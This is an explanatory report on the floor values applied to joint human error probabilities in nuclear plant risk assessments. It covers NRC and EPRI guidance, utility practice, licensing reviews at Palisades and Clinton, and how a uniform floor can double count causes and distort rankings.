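The 1% and the 0.3 are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If bad situations raised the HEP only to 0.1, with the same average, the joint HEP for three actions would be about 1.1E-5, almost the same as with the shared cause. A fairly modest variation in conditions can therefore justify a floor near 1E-5, while a larger variation requires a much higher one. Nobody has good enough data to say which amount of variation is closer to the truth for a given plant.

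### Where a floor of 1E-5 does not help

In the illustration with an HEP of 0.3 in bad situations, an analyst who wrongly assumed that the three actions were independent would calculate 1E-6. The floor would raise this to 1E-5, which is still 27 times too low. Assuming low dependence would give 2.5E-5, about 11 times too low. For two actions, the analyst who assumed independence would calculate 1E-4 when the correct value is 9.5E-4, and the floor would have no effect because 1E-4 is already above it. A floor therefore offers little protection against a poor dependence method when a cut set contains only a few actions.

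The floor also covers only the human part of a cut set. Presley and colleagues note that the organizational weaknesses behind several human errors can also cause equipment failures, alone or together with human errors. In the feedwater example, the analyst multiplies the probability that the automatic start fails by the joint HEP. If the same poor maintenance damaged both the automatic start and an instrument that the operators need, that multiplication would be wrong, and a floor on the joint HEP might not correct it. This is a serious concern because design and maintenance errors were so common in the event reviews. Analysts generally do not model such links in PRAs, and rely on the plant's other safety measures and on monitoring of its performance to control them.

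### Taking the larger value or adding a residual

The formula for a shared cause adds q to the probability of failure from other causes, as MERMOS does with its residual for a single action. NRC's suggested minimum only replaces values below it. As with single actions, adding q and using q as the minimum give results that never differ by more than a factor of two.

For the three feedwater actions at low dependence, taking the larger value gives 2.5E-5 and adding gives 3.5E-5. With the firewater connection as a fourth action, the results are 1E-5 and about 1.1E-5. Adding therefore gives slightly more credit for the fourth action, which lowers the joint HEP by a factor of 3.1 rather than 2.5.

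Adding the floor to the calculated probability is easier to defend in principle, and it preserves the order of the combinations, so five actions still get a slightly lower probability than four. Taking the larger of the two values is easier to check, because it changes only the combinations below the floor, and a reviewer can list them. The choice of method matters less than the value of the floor, which is uncertain by far more than a factor of two. With either method, an analyst who treats each cut set separately may count the same event, such as an operator's heart attack, several times. Modeling it as a single shared event would avoid this.

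### A floor does not name a cause

EPRI objects that a minimum value is of little use for finding ways to improve a plant, because its cause is undefined. A plant can change an alarm if a calculated HEP is high because the alarm is hard to notice, but it can't tell what to fix from a joint HEP that is 1E-5 only because of the floor. Presley and colleagues add that many of the missing causes, such as a weak safety culture, affect the whole plant. Raising the joint HEP in one sequence after another does little to help managers deal with them.

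EPRI compares the floor with another placeholder, the sudden rupture of the reactor vessel. Analysts usually model the rupture as a single event that leads straight to core damage, with a frequency too low to affect decisions. When they compare the plant before and after a modification, the rupture adds the same amount to both totals and cancels out. A joint HEP at the floor, however, is multiplied by the frequencies of upsets and the probabilities of equipment failures. If the modification changes any of these, the floor's arbitrary value affects the comparison and can influence the decision.

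The best reply is that a floor marks the point at which the model stops being informative. EPRI suggests finding the critical value, the minimum at which the conclusion would change, and then asking whether that value is plausible. As an illustration, suppose a modification means that four operator actions become the only protection against an upset that occurs once in five years, and that the plant may accept an increase in CDF of up to 1E-6 per year. The critical joint HEP is

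0.000001 / 0.2 = 0.000005, or 5E-6

With the low-dependence value of 1.25E-6, the increase is 2.5E-7 per year and the plant could go ahead. A floor of 1E-5 raises the increase to 2E-6 per year, which is too high for the plant to go ahead. The decision depends on whether the true joint HEP is above or below 5E-6. This cannot be determined from the model, so the analyst has to look at the actions themselves. If all four actions rely on one water level instrument, for example, the plant could add an independent one. If they are hours apart and a new shift takes over in between, a value below 5E-6 may be justified.

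This reply holds only if the analyst reports where the floor determined the result. If the reported CDF combines floor values with calculated ones without saying which are which, decision-makers may mistake an assumption about unknown causes for an estimate of how well the crew performs.

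## How do EPRI guidance and plant practice vary the floor?

Under NRC guidance, analysts can use a joint HEP below 1E-5 if they justify it. In 2010, some plants had no joint minimum, while others used values from 1E-5 down to 5E-7. EPRI documented these practices in an informal survey and proposed replacing them with a graded floor that depends on how closely the actions are linked, with no minimum for independent actions.

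### What the plants did

EPRI's survey covered most US utilities with nuclear plants at several sites. Six utilities gave seven responses, because one followed different practices at two of its plants.

| Utility | Minimum joint HEP |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | None, but analysts review very low values and run sensitivity studies on those below 1E-8 |
| C | None |
| D, first plant | 1E-6 for actions required within 24 hours; 5E-7 for later actions with additional cues |
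| D, second plant | 1E-5 for time windows under 12 hours; 1E-6 for windows approaching 12 hours; none for two selected scenarios |
| E | 1E-6 with less than 15 hours available; 5E-7 with more |
| F | 1E-5 for two actions and 1E-6 for three or four at one plant; 1E-6 at the others |

All four responses with a floor allowed values below 1E-5 in at least some cases. At one of its plants, Utility D also exempted actions that had different symptoms, occurred at widely different times and involved different crew members. Utility F cited NUREG-1792 for a minimum of 1E-5 on single actions, although NRC suggested that figure for combinations. Utility F had to substitute this minimum for only 3 of the 253 HFEs it reported on.

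At Utility D's first plant, one combination with a floor of 1E-6 consists of four failures by the operators: to control the reactor's water level with high-pressure injection, to lower the pressure so that other pumps can inject, to restore cooling to an electrical switchgear room, and to connect a portable generator to a battery charger. These actions are due between 10 minutes and 6 hours after the upset.

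The same plant used 5E-7 for failing to start long-term cooling of the suppression pool (the pool of water in the earlier boiling water reactor example) and then failing to vent the containment building. It had calculated an HEP between 1E-6 and 1E-5 for the pool cooling alone, so a joint minimum of 1E-5 would have been too high.

Utility D's second plant applied a minimum of 1E-5 to a failure to start feed-and-bleed cooling combined with a failure several hours later to refill the fuel tank of an emergency compressor. When the combination also included a failure to refill the auxiliary feedwater tank within about 12 hours, the minimum dropped to 1E-6. The plant set no lower limit for the four-failure sequence described in the first section.

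The seven responses show that the industry had no common practice and that many plants did not treat 1E-5 as an absolute limit, but not how common each practice was. Three of the six utilities had no joint floor, and even if the six had been a random sample, the share of all utilities without one could have been anywhere from about 12% to 88%. EPRI did not ask how much the floors changed the plants' estimates of CDF. No respondent reported that a peer reviewer had criticized its minimum values, though EPRI had heard of such criticism at other plants.

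Practice still varied six years later. Presley and colleagues found that later guidance documents often repeated NRC's suggested minimum, sometimes relaxing it to 1E-6, and that neither number had a particular technical basis. Some plants kept a floor in their models but lowered it to 1E-6, 1E-7 or zero for selected scenarios.

### EPRI's tests for dependence

Most of the plants with a floor varied it with time. More time gives a crew more chances to notice a mistake, but does not guarantee they will. EPRI proposed looking at the conditions that would help the crew notice. Its joint minimums apply to actions that serve different safety functions, such as removing heat from the core or keeping it covered with water. The minimum is 1E-5 if dependence is low and 1E-6 if it is very low. If the actions are independent, the analyst uses the calculated value, however small.

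For dependence to be very low, all of these conditions must hold:

- The second action comes late enough for the state of the plant to show that the first response has not worked.
- The procedures make clear when the second action is necessary, based on the state of the plant.
- Someone who is not trying to restore the first function, such as the shift supervisor, watches for the need for the second action.
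- An alarm accompanies the indication that the crew needs to act.
- The crew is not following an overriding strategy of trying to recover the first function.

The last condition matters because a crew determined to restart a failed system may put off everything else. Dependence is low if all the conditions hold except the alarm. It is high if the actions come close together, the workload is heavy and distracting, the plant's state is ambiguous, and the training or procedures are inadequate. Dependence is moderate for cases in between.

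To count as independent, the actions must serve different critical safety functions and be well apart in time, and the crew must have succeeded in between at something that forms part of the accident sequence. EPRI reasons that a crew that has just performed a critical safety function must have regained a correct understanding of the plant, even if it failed earlier.

### Two actions hours apart

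One of Utility F's scenarios involves a small leak from the reactor's cooling circuit. The failures in it include the crew failing to cool the reactor down rapidly and later failing to start high-pressure recirculation, in which pumps reuse water that has collected in the containment building. For example, assume that these two actions are several hours apart and meet every test for very low dependence, except perhaps the one for an alarm. Assume also that their HEPs are 0.0001 and 0.001, which gives a product of 1E-7.

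If only a gauge shows that the pumps' storage tank is running low, dependence is low and the minimum is 1E-5. If the tank has a low-level alarm, dependence is very low and the minimum is 1E-6.

In the third row of the table, the crew succeeds at an action between the two failures by starting auxiliary feedwater by hand after the automatic start fails. Under EPRI's tests, this success makes the two failed actions independent.

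| Situation | Dependence | EPRI's minimum | Strict reading of NUREG-1792 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm for the second action | Low | 1E-5 | 1E-5 |
| Alarm for the second action | Very low | 1E-6 | 1E-5 |
| Success in between, with or without an alarm | Independent | None; the calculated value is 1E-7 | 1E-5 |

The reported joint HEP may change by less than the minimum does. With the usual conditional probability of 0.05 for low dependence, the calculated value is 0.0001 × 0.05 = 5E-6. The analyst raises this to 1E-5 if there is no alarm, but keeps it if there is one because it is then above the minimum, so the alarm only halves the result. A full tenfold reduction would also require a much smaller conditional probability, and EPRI does not give one for very low dependence.

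### Whether independent actions need a floor

NRC's suggestion covers all the HFEs in a cut set, including independent ones. A strict reader would therefore use 1E-5 in every row of the table. EPRI thinks NRC may have meant the figure to prompt analysts to check for overlooked dependence, but notes that many people treat it as an absolute minimum.

A good argument for the strict reading is that an analyst who misses a dependency between actions will judge them independent, and EPRI's exemption then removes the floor that would have limited the effect of the mistake. The products of the individual error probabilities are also smallest when the actions are judged independent.

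The successful action between the two failures is a reasonable answer to part of this argument, because it makes a lasting misunderstanding or an incapacitated crew much less likely. It is weaker evidence against a hidden fault that affects only the two failed actions. If a technician had miscalibrated the instruments for both, the crew could still start auxiliary feedwater using other instruments. But an analyst can offer EPRI's tests as the justification that NRC asks for, so the two documents conflict only on the strict reading.

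### Why the limit belongs to the function

Analysts have no standard for how finely to divide the operators' work into HFEs. EPRI describes three ways to model the loss of feedwater. An analyst can use a single HFE for failing to remove the heat, use a separate HFE for each of the three responses, or add an HFE for failing to recognize that the plant needs cooling. The plant and its crew are the same in all three models, so the minimum should also be the same. A minimum of 1E-4 on each HFE would keep the first model's probability at or above 1E-4 but let the product of the three HFEs in the second fall to 1E-12.

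Splitting an action can also raise the minimum. One analyst might model failure to start feed-and-bleed cooling as a single HFE, while another uses two, one for failing to enter the right procedure and one for failing to carry out the step. Either failure is enough to prevent cooling, so their probabilities add. With a minimum of 1E-5 on each HFE, the lowest possible total is 1E-5 for the first analyst and 2E-5 for the second.

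EPRI therefore attaches the limit to the safety function. Utility F's rule instead depends on the number of HFEs, so an analyst could lower the minimum from 1E-5 to 1E-6 by splitting one of two actions into two alternatives that must both fail, even though nothing at the plant had changed.

The limits for several ways of performing a single function are 1E-4 at low dependence and 1E-5 at very low dependence, ten times higher than the limits for different functions. The higher limits make sense because one faulty set of instruments could defeat every way of performing a function, whereas several sets would have to fail before several functions were defeated. EPRI allows 1E-6 only for familiar, well-practiced responses with plenty of time, many indications and a light workload.

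EPRI's proposal can therefore be stricter than NRC's suggestion. The three feedwater actions serve one function, so at low dependence their minimum would be 1E-4, four times the calculated value of 2.5E-5.

To put such a limit into a model, the analyst can create one event for it and connect it to each of the function's HFEs through an OR gate, so that either event is enough for the action to fail. Because the same event appears each time, the model does not count it twice. EPRI's 2025 method extends this idea to almost all operator actions. But many PRAs use one fault tree, a diagram of how failures combine, for all their accident sequences, and the same group of HFEs may need different minimums in different sequences. The analyst therefore has to work out the timing and conditions of each sequence.

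### How much depends on judgment

Grading the floor is more realistic than using a single value, because two actions hours apart, with a supervisor watching for the second, are less likely to fail together than two actions within ten minutes that rely on the same misleading display. Grading also gives a plant credit for adding an alarm.

EPRI's numbers are no better founded than NRC's, since both rely on assumptions and expert judgment. The factor of ten for an alarm implies that the alarm would prevent nine out of ten joint failures. That may be about right for a crew that has lost track of the tank level, but it is too generous if the alarm uses the same faulty level sensor as the gauge, and EPRI's tests do not require a separate sensor. An alarm would normally also lower the second action's HEP, so the analyst may be crediting the alarm twice.

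The proposal also has a gap at moderate dependence, where EPRI sets no joint minimum and the analyst uses the calculated value. This is usually high enough, but not always. Four actions with an HEP of 0.001 each and a conditional probability of 0.15 for each later failure give

0.001 × 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 3.4E-6

If the same actions had low dependence, the minimum would be 1E-5. Taken literally, the rules therefore allow a lower joint HEP when the actions are more dependent. An analyst could avoid this by applying a minimum of at least 1E-5 to moderate and high dependence too.

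A more serious weakness is that the same judgment determines both the calculated value and the minimum. An analyst who underestimates dependence gets a joint HEP that is too low and also lowers the floor that should catch the error, whereas a fixed floor would stay the same. In the leak example, wrongly rating low dependence as independence would change the result from 1E-5 to 1E-7.

EPRI acknowledges that its tests require significant judgment. A reviewer can easily check whether an alarm exists or how many hours separate two actions, but it is harder to check whether a procedure is "clear" or whether the supervisor would be independent of the crew's first mistake.

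*Next Generation Human Reliability Analysis* (Julius, Moieni and colleagues, 2014) describes the EPRI HRA Calculator, a program whose user group represents all US nuclear plants. The program applies rules to suggest one of the five usual levels of dependence, which do not include "very low". The rules that EPRI reproduced in 2010 cover the crew, cues, timing, staffing, location and stress, but not whether a success came between the failures. Two actions could therefore have zero dependence in the program and still not count as independent under EPRI's tests for the floor, so the analyst would have to rate them a second time.

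Presley and colleagues later described the 2010 proposal as a screening approach that substitutes for detailed dependence analysis, and EPRI's 2016 procedure uses the floor mainly in a sensitivity study. But the 2010 values are still in use. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) cites them as support for a probability as low as 1E-5 that a crew concentrates on the wrong problem when it has more than an hour to recover, though it recommends 5E-5 because the uncertainty is large. The paper also reports that the 2024 edition of the US standard for PRAs requires analysts to define a floor value, so plants can no longer leave it undefined, as three of the six utilities did in 2010.

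## How does the US regulator treat values below the floor?

NRC accepts a joint HEP below 1E-5 if the analyst gives a good reason for it, and no NRC regulation sets a number. In 2005, NRC only suggested 1E-5, but its reviewers now ask plants to defend lower values before NRC approves changes that rely on a PRA. Guidance on fires contributed much to this change.

### The fire guidance

In July 2012, NRC and EPRI published their final guidelines for human reliability analysis in fires (NUREG-1921). Cooper, Hill and colleagues (2011), in *Updates to EPRI/NRC-RES Fire HRA Guidelines*, expected plants to use the guidelines when they moved to a newer fire protection rule. That rule lets a plant use a PRA to justify some departures from fixed fire protection requirements.

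Section 6.2 gives the floor, which Chawla (2014) summarizes in *Request for Additional Information*, an NRC email to a plant owner, as 1E-5 "with justifications for lower values". An analyst can therefore use 1E-5 without a special argument but has to justify each lower value individually. The plant owner Exelon points out in *Response to Request for Additional Information Regarding License Amendment Requests to Adopt* (2020) that section 6.2 also calls 1E-5 a suggestion and says it can distort some risk results.

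Fires give analysts a particular reason to want a floor. A fire can damage cables, making instruments give false readings and equipment start or stop by itself. Fires at the Browns Ferry and Narora plants caused many such faults at once. NRC states in the guidelines that no method can directly estimate how much operators would be distracted by false alarms that the model leaves out, and that there have been too few such accidents to support a general approach. It thinks the distraction could have almost no effect or could cause an action to fail, or anything in between.

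The fire rule gave this guidance its force by incorporating an industry standard, NFPA 805, which requires the methods and data in a PRA to be acceptable to the authority in charge, in this case NRC. Reviewers can therefore ask a plant to defend any departure from guidance that NRC has accepted. A plant that applies the 1E-5 floor throughout avoids having to do this. One model described earlier had 1,292 combinations of human failures, so defending every value below the floor could take much more work than adopting the floor, even where the floor is too high.

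### Palisades, 2014

Entergy, the owner of the Palisades plant in Michigan, applied in December 2012 to move to the new fire rule. A year later, in answer to a question, it described how it assessed dependence, giving the example that at zero dependence the conditional HEP of a later action equals its ordinary HEP.

In the email of 21 May 2014, Chawla passed on the NRC reviewers' objection that such a method sets no lower limit, so joint HEPs "may take on any value". The reviewers asked Entergy to describe and justify the joint HEPs in the cut sets of its fire PRA, including any below the floor. If Entergy had not applied a floor as the guidelines describe, it had to supply new risk results.

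Another question in the same email concerned some control room actions that Entergy had treated as if they took place in different locations, although the guidelines called for high dependence between them. Entergy had argued that the guidelines were unrealistic on this point. The reviewers did not accept this as a sufficient reason and asked for a specific justification, based on time and distance, for each set of actions. Otherwise Entergy had to follow the accepted method.

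Entergy answered the question about the floor in its letter of 17 June, according to *Response to Request for Additional Information* (Vitale, 2014). The new risk results were due by 19 August, in a calculation that combined many other corrections, including those for cabinet fires and the failure of fire barriers, so the total would not by itself show how much the floor had changed the result. The request shows how NRC's reviewers read the guidelines, but not which values below 1E-5, if any, NRC finally accepted.

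### Clinton, 2020

Exelon applied in April 2020 for two changes at its Clinton plant in Illinois. One concerned completion times, which limit how long a plant may keep running with safety equipment out of service. Exelon wanted to calculate some of these times from the plant's risk, up to a maximum of 30 days. The other would let Exelon use the PRA to sort equipment by its importance to safety, and so decide how strictly to treat it.

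Exelon had told NRC that it might apply a floor of 1E-6 or 5E-7, depending on the timing of the actions. On 27 October 2020, NRC asked which minimum values Exelon used in its internal events PRA, the part of the model that covers upsets such as equipment failures and pipe breaks inside the plant. For each joint HEP below 1E-6, NRC wanted evidence that Exelon had properly addressed the relevant human actions. It also wanted Exelon to show that the minimum values did not adversely affect either application.

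At Palisades, the reviewers had asked for a justification of each value below 1E-5. The two requests show that reviewers did not always use 1E-5 as the threshold below which a plant must justify every value. They do not prove that NRC relaxed its position in between, because one concerned a fire PRA and the other an internal events PRA.

Exelon answered on 24 November that it used a floor of 1E-6, or 5E-7 if the time for completing at least one of the actions was longer than 15 hours. This is almost the same as Utility E's rule in EPRI's 2010 survey. The 15-hour condition is weak evidence of independence, since a combination could meet it with three actions in the first hour and a fourth much later. But the condition only halves the floor, so wrongly assuming independence would matter less than the choice of 1E-6 over 1E-5.

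Exelon did not defend the values one by one. Instead it raised the floor to 1E-5, solved the model again and compared the completion times. It also tested a related problem. Peer reviewers had warned that its search for combinations might have missed important ones, because it had set the HEPs to 0.1 and discarded every cut set below 5E-9 per year. At those settings, a cut set with seven human failures survives only if the rest of it has a frequency of at least

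5E-9 / 0.1⁷ = 0.05 per year

A cut set just under that limit, with a joint HEP of 1E-6, would have a true frequency of almost 5E-8 per year, ten times the cutoff. Exelon replied that a deeper search would mostly find such long combinations, and that applying the floor to them would artificially skew the results. It nevertheless searched the cut sets of its finished model for combinations it had not yet adjusted for dependence, and added them in a separate run.

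The table gives the completion times in days for four of the ten cases Exelon tested.

| Equipment out of service | Clinton's model | Floor raised to 1E-5 | Combinations added | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure core spray | 27.7 | 26.2 | 27.2 | 25.8 |
| One diesel generator | 12.8 | 12.8 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| One offsite power circuit and one diesel generator | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
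| One battery charger | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 9.0 |

Raising the floor shortened the completion time by about 5% in two of the ten cases and by less than 0.2% in the others. Exelon equated the 5% with about half a day, but its own figures show a reduction of 1.5 days. In the other eight cases, adding the missing combinations had a larger effect than raising the floor. Exelon thought this second effect was overstated, because its software had assigned high or complete dependence to several of the new combinations by default.

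These runs are less reassuring than the percentages suggest. The completion times match a limit of 1E-5 on the added probability of core damage:

completion time in days = 365 × 1E-5 / increase in CDF per year

With the high-pressure core spray out of service, the increase in CDF is 1.35E-5 from internal events, 1.12E-4 from fires and 6.4E-6 from earthquakes, which gives a completion time of 27.7 days. The higher floor raised the internal events part by 56%, to 2.1E-5. The completion time fell by only 5% because fires made up 85% of the total, and Exelon left the fire results unchanged. If the fire part had also risen by 56%, the time would have dropped to about 18 days. This is only an illustration, because the fire model may have used a different floor or been less sensitive to it. Testing only the internal events model is not enough to show how the floor affects a completion time that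 depends mostly on fires.

Exelon used two importance measures to sort equipment. Fussell-Vesely importance is roughly the share of total risk that comes from cut sets containing a given failure. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which risk would rise if the failure were certain. An item counts as important if its Fussell-Vesely values add up to more than 0.005, or if its risk achievement worth is above 2 (above 20 for a failure of several components from a common cause).

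With the floor at 1E-5, the risk achievement worth of an electrical bus rose from 1.26 to 2.19 and that of a pressure transmitter from 1.45 to 2.41, both above the threshold of 2. Exelon concluded that neither would change category, because the bus already counted as important in the fire PRA and the transmitter belonged to a system that was already important. At a plant without this other evidence of importance, the choice between a floor of 1E-6 and one of 1E-5 could have changed how strictly the plant treated the equipment.

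Exelon's letter presents the applicant's case. Exelon answered a request about individual values with a test of the overall result, but the letter does not show that NRC considered this enough.

### What counts as a justification

NRC gives its own analysts more detailed advice in *Risk Assessment of Operational Events*, a handbook for assessing the risk of plant events and inspection findings. In the December 2025 edition, the joint minimum is still 1E-5, but an analyst may go lower with "a good basis for little or no dependence" among the failures. NRC also refers its analysts to EPRI's graded values, including the exemption for independent actions.

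An analyst assessing an inspection finding must discuss any lower minimum with a human reliability specialist before using it, and must document the reasons. The analyst must consider whether the later action has different indications that provide new information, how much time is available, and how the crew divides the work. They also consider whether a new shift would take over and whether the crew would have succeeded at something that corrected its understanding of the plant.

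In the previous section's example of a small leak, the crew fails to cool the reactor rapidly and later fails to start recirculation. An alarm on the storage tank would help to justify a lower value if it gives the crew new information. A four-hour gap is a weaker argument, because a shift change would fall within it in only one accident in three, assuming 12-hour shifts and accidents equally likely at any hour. NRC therefore asks whether the time for both actions is longer than a whole shift. The handbook also cites Three Mile Island, where operators had many hours and still made mistakes.

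Success at another action is good evidence only if it is related to the failures. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, give the example of restoring power, which is done partly in the control room and partly elsewhere in the plant. A worker's success elsewhere in the plant may not correct a mistaken belief in the control room. In the leak example, starting auxiliary feedwater by hand would be better evidence if the operators who did it were also responsible for recirculation.

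A sensitivity run like Exelon's shows whether a decision would change if the joint HEP were 1E-5 instead of 1E-6. That is often all a reviewer needs to know, although it does not show that 1E-6 is correct. The run must cover the model that matters for the decision. At Palisades, Entergy had reported how a change in the HEPs of less important actions would affect its internal events results, and NRC asked how the same change would affect the fire results. A plant also has to repeat the run for each new use of the PRA, whereas evidence that two actions are independent can carry over to other decisions about the same accident.

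The strength of the evidence needed to justify a value below the floor depends on the floor's purpose. NRC reports in the handbook that it consulted the people who wrote the 2005 report. Their main concern was dependence, and they included the minimum to make sure that analysts considered it. This supports EPRI's view that the figure was meant to prompt analysts to look for links between actions. On that view, an analyst who has looked carefully and found none could reasonably use a lower value. But if the floor also covers causes that nobody has thought of, checking the known links is not enough.

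The handbook also has a minimum of 1E-5 for a single action. NRC allows values as low as 1E-6 if the action meets all of EPRI's conditions for that value and a specialist confirms the analysis.

### No number in the dependence method

Kichline and colleagues give no minimum joint HEP in IDHEAS-DEP, the NRC's newer method for assessing dependence. They write that human failures remain subject to a minimum "if applicable", but do not explain how to apply one. The NRC published the method as a research letter, which is not regulatory guidance.

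The method still allows for a floor. In the screening step, the analyst goes through a list of ways the first failure could make the second more likely, such as stress, a shared wrong belief or a lack of staff. If none applies, the second action keeps its ordinary HEP. Kichline and colleagues warn that this does not make the two failures independent, and that a minimum may still apply. The warning is sensible because the analyst has ruled out only the links on the list.

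They also allow analysts to skip the dependence analysis when the floor is higher than any joint HEP that dependence could produce. With complete dependence, the joint HEP equals the HEP of the first action. If that HEP is 1E-3, the joint HEP could be as high as 1E-3, and a floor of 1E-5 could not replace the analysis. The shortcut is therefore safe only if the first HEP is no higher than the floor or the analyst can put an upper limit on the dependence in advance.

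### The PRA standard

Requirement HR-G7 of the US standard for PRAs, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society, covers several human actions in the same accident sequence. The 2009 edition required analysts to assess how dependent the actions were and calculate a joint HEP that reflected this, but it did not require them to set a minimum. A peer review in 2009 found that Clinton's dependence method met the standard, but NRC still asked about its floor in 2020.

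Thornsbury and colleagues cite HR-G7 in the 2024 edition as the source of the new requirement to define a floor, but they do not say that the standard prescribes a value. If it prescribes none, a plant could define a floor of 1E-5, 1E-6 or lower. The requirement would make the choice visible to reviewers, who would still have to judge whether the value suits the actions and the decision.

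## What goes wrong when one floor is applied to every combination?

A single floor for every combination is easy to apply and review. But it can count one cause of failure many times, rank accident sequences in the wrong order and make the model much slower to solve. It has also made some events at shut-down reactors look more serious than they otherwise would have. In 2016, EPRI proposed leaving the floor out of the main model and using it only as a test.

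### Counting one cause many times

Presley and colleagues explain double counting with two cut sets that start with the same initiating event. The first contains human failures 1, 2 and 3, and the second contains failures 1, 2 and 4. If both joint HEPs are below 1E-5, the analyst raises each to 1E-5, and the software adds the results:

initiating event × 1E-5 + initiating event × 1E-5 = initiating event × 2E-5

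Suppose the floor represents a single cause, a heart attack that has a probability of 1E-5 and would defeat all four actions. One heart attack would then produce both combinations, so the correct total is the initiating event frequency times 1E-5. The software doubles this total because the two joint HEPs are separate, unlinked entries in the model.

With more combinations the error grows. Assume that an upset occurs once in ten years and leads to core damage unless the crew restores cooling in one of five ways. The crew can fail at two of these in only one way each, at two others in two ways each, and at the last in five ways. That makes 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 combinations of five failures. At an HEP of 0.01 and low dependence, each combination has a calculated joint HEP of 6.25E-8, so the floor replaces all 20 values:

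20 × 0.1 × 1E-5 = 2E-5 per year

If one shared cause explains all 20, the floor should contribute only 0.1 × 1E-5 = 1E-6 per year.

NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers plant changes that rely on a PRA, treats an increase in CDF below 1E-6 per year as very small. NRC will consider an increase between 1E-6 and 1E-5 if the plant's total CDF is below 1E-4, but does not normally consider an increase above 1E-5. If a proposed change made the plant depend on these five actions, the total of 2E-5 would normally rule it out. An analyst who had used one HFE for each way of restoring cooling would have had a single combination and a total of 1E-6, which is on the boundary of the "very small" range. The decision would therefore depend on how finely the analyst had divided the crew's work.

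Adding the cut sets is sometimes correct. Suppose one cut set requires pump A to fail and another requires pump B to fail. A heart attack during the accident with pump A is a different event from one during the accident with pump B, so the analyst should add the two frequencies. The same is true of cut sets with different initiating events. Double counting is serious mainly among cut sets that share an initiating event and equipment failures and differ only in the human failures.

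A floor also rarely stands for a single cause. Presley and colleagues describe it as an unspecified mix of causes, some specific to one scenario and some not. Let s be the share of the floor that comes from a cause common to all N combinations, and assume that the rest comes from causes specific to each one. Then

total = initiating event × floor × (s + N × (1 − s))

In the example, the total is 2.9E-6 per year if the common cause makes up 90% of the floor, and 1.05E-5 if it makes up half. Nobody knows the share, so the correct total could be anywhere between 1E-6 and 2E-5. Double counting might compensate for a floor that is too low, but only by luck, because the number of cut sets is unrelated to how often a common cause, such as an operator's heart attack, occurs.

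### Sequences in the wrong order

A PRA is meant to identify the accidents that contribute most to a plant's risk, so that the plant can train operators for them and improve its defenses. Presley and colleagues object that a uniform floor gives a sequence with two or three chances to recover the same value as one with four or five.

A sequence might have two operator actions, the first with an HEP of 0.0001 and the second with low dependence on the first. Their joint HEP is 0.0001 × 0.05 = 5E-6. This is 80 times the 6.25E-8 for the five actions in the previous example, but the floor raises both to 1E-5.

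The floor can even reverse the ranking of two sequences. If the upset in the two-action sequence occurs once in ten years, the upset in the five-action sequence occurs every year, and neither sequence needs an equipment failure, the calculated frequencies are 5E-7 and 6.25E-8 per year. The two-action sequence is then eight times as frequent. The floor raises the frequencies to 1E-6 and 1E-5 per year, which makes the five-action sequence appear ten times as frequent. A training manager who relied on these results would spend time on the accident that already has the most protection.

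An analyst can be much more confident that five chances to recover are better than two than about how much better they are. The floor erases this order, which is often enough for ranking, even if the dependence analysis is too unreliable to support the factor of 80 between 5E-6 and 6.25E-8. Five chances may not be better than two if all five actions depend on the same instrument or the same belief about the plant. The analyst should then correct the dependence levels for that case instead of erasing the order everywhere.

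### Equipment that gains or loses importance

EPRI warned in 2010 that a minimum value also changes the importance of the other events in the same cut sets. If we add a pump to the 20 combinations, core damage requires the upset, the failure of the pump (one in a hundred demands) and the five human failures. We assume that all other accidents contribute 1E-5 per year, and we use Clinton's thresholds for important equipment, which are a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.005 and a risk achievement worth of 2.

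| Treatment of the 20 combinations | Frequency of the pump's cut sets, per year | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated values | 1.25E-9 | 0.0001 | 1.01 |
| Floor on each combination | 2E-7 | 0.02 | 2.9 |
| One shared cause with a probability of 1E-5 | About 1E-8 | 0.001 | 1.1 |

The pump exceeds both thresholds only when the floor applies to each combination separately. It stays well below them when the model instead uses a shared cause with the same probability. In this example, the pump's importance comes from the double counting rather than from the belief that operators have a limit.

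Equipment elsewhere in the plant can lose importance. Without the pump, the 20 combinations add 2E-5 per year to the CDF and bring it from 1E-5 to 3E-5. A valve that had a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.012 and a risk achievement worth of 3 in the original total would still have the same cut sets, but its share of the larger total would be only 0.004, and its risk achievement worth would fall to about 1.7. The valve would then be below both thresholds, and the plant might maintain it less strictly, even though a floor seems cautious because it can never lower the estimated CDF.

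The distortion is likely to be worst at plants with the most protection. EPRI's example is some European reactors with a second, separate set of safety systems in a bunker. So many independent systems would have to fail that ordinary equipment failures contribute little to the total risk. EPRI expects the minimum values to be among the largest contributors there, along with failures of several similar components from a common cause.

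### A slower model

Analysts usually apply the floor after the software has generated the cut sets, using a list of rules that replace each combination's value with its joint HEP. A cut set has to survive until the software reaches the rule for it. Grobbelaar and colleagues therefore first solve the model with high temporary HEPs, which they lower as far as they safely can to save time. The product of the temporary values in a combination must be no lower than the joint HEP that will replace it. For n actions with the same temporary value, the lowest safe value is

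temporary HEP = (joint HEP)^(1/n)

In one example, three actions have a joint HEP of 3E-4, so each needs a temporary value of 0.067. Five actions with a joint HEP of 6.25E-8 would need only 0.036 each, but a floor of 1E-5 raises this to 0.1. An action that belongs to several combinations needs a value high enough for all of them. One long combination at the floor can therefore make the software generate many extra, mostly negligible cut sets for shorter combinations.

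The floor also leaves more cut sets in the final results. With a cutoff of 1E-12 per year, a combination at the floor of 1E-5 stays in the results if the initiating event and the equipment failures together have a frequency of at least 1E-7 per year. If the joint HEP were 6.25E-8, that frequency would have to be at least 1.6E-5 per year. Grobbelaar and colleagues counted the cut sets in a model with 89 HFEs after setting every HEP to 1.0, which leaves only the frequency of the other events. They found 2,190 cut sets above 1E-7 and 69 above 1E-5. The floor could keep up to 2,190 cut sets in the results, compared with fewer than 69 if every combination had the lower value.

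Modern software can handle 2,190 cut sets easily, but analysts use lower cutoffs for rarer outcomes, such as a large early release of radioactive material. With a cutoff of 1E-14, the floor could keep up to 40,239 cut sets in the same model. Presley and colleagues report that the effect varies greatly between plants and models, and that in some models a floor makes the calculation take far longer but barely changes the risk results.

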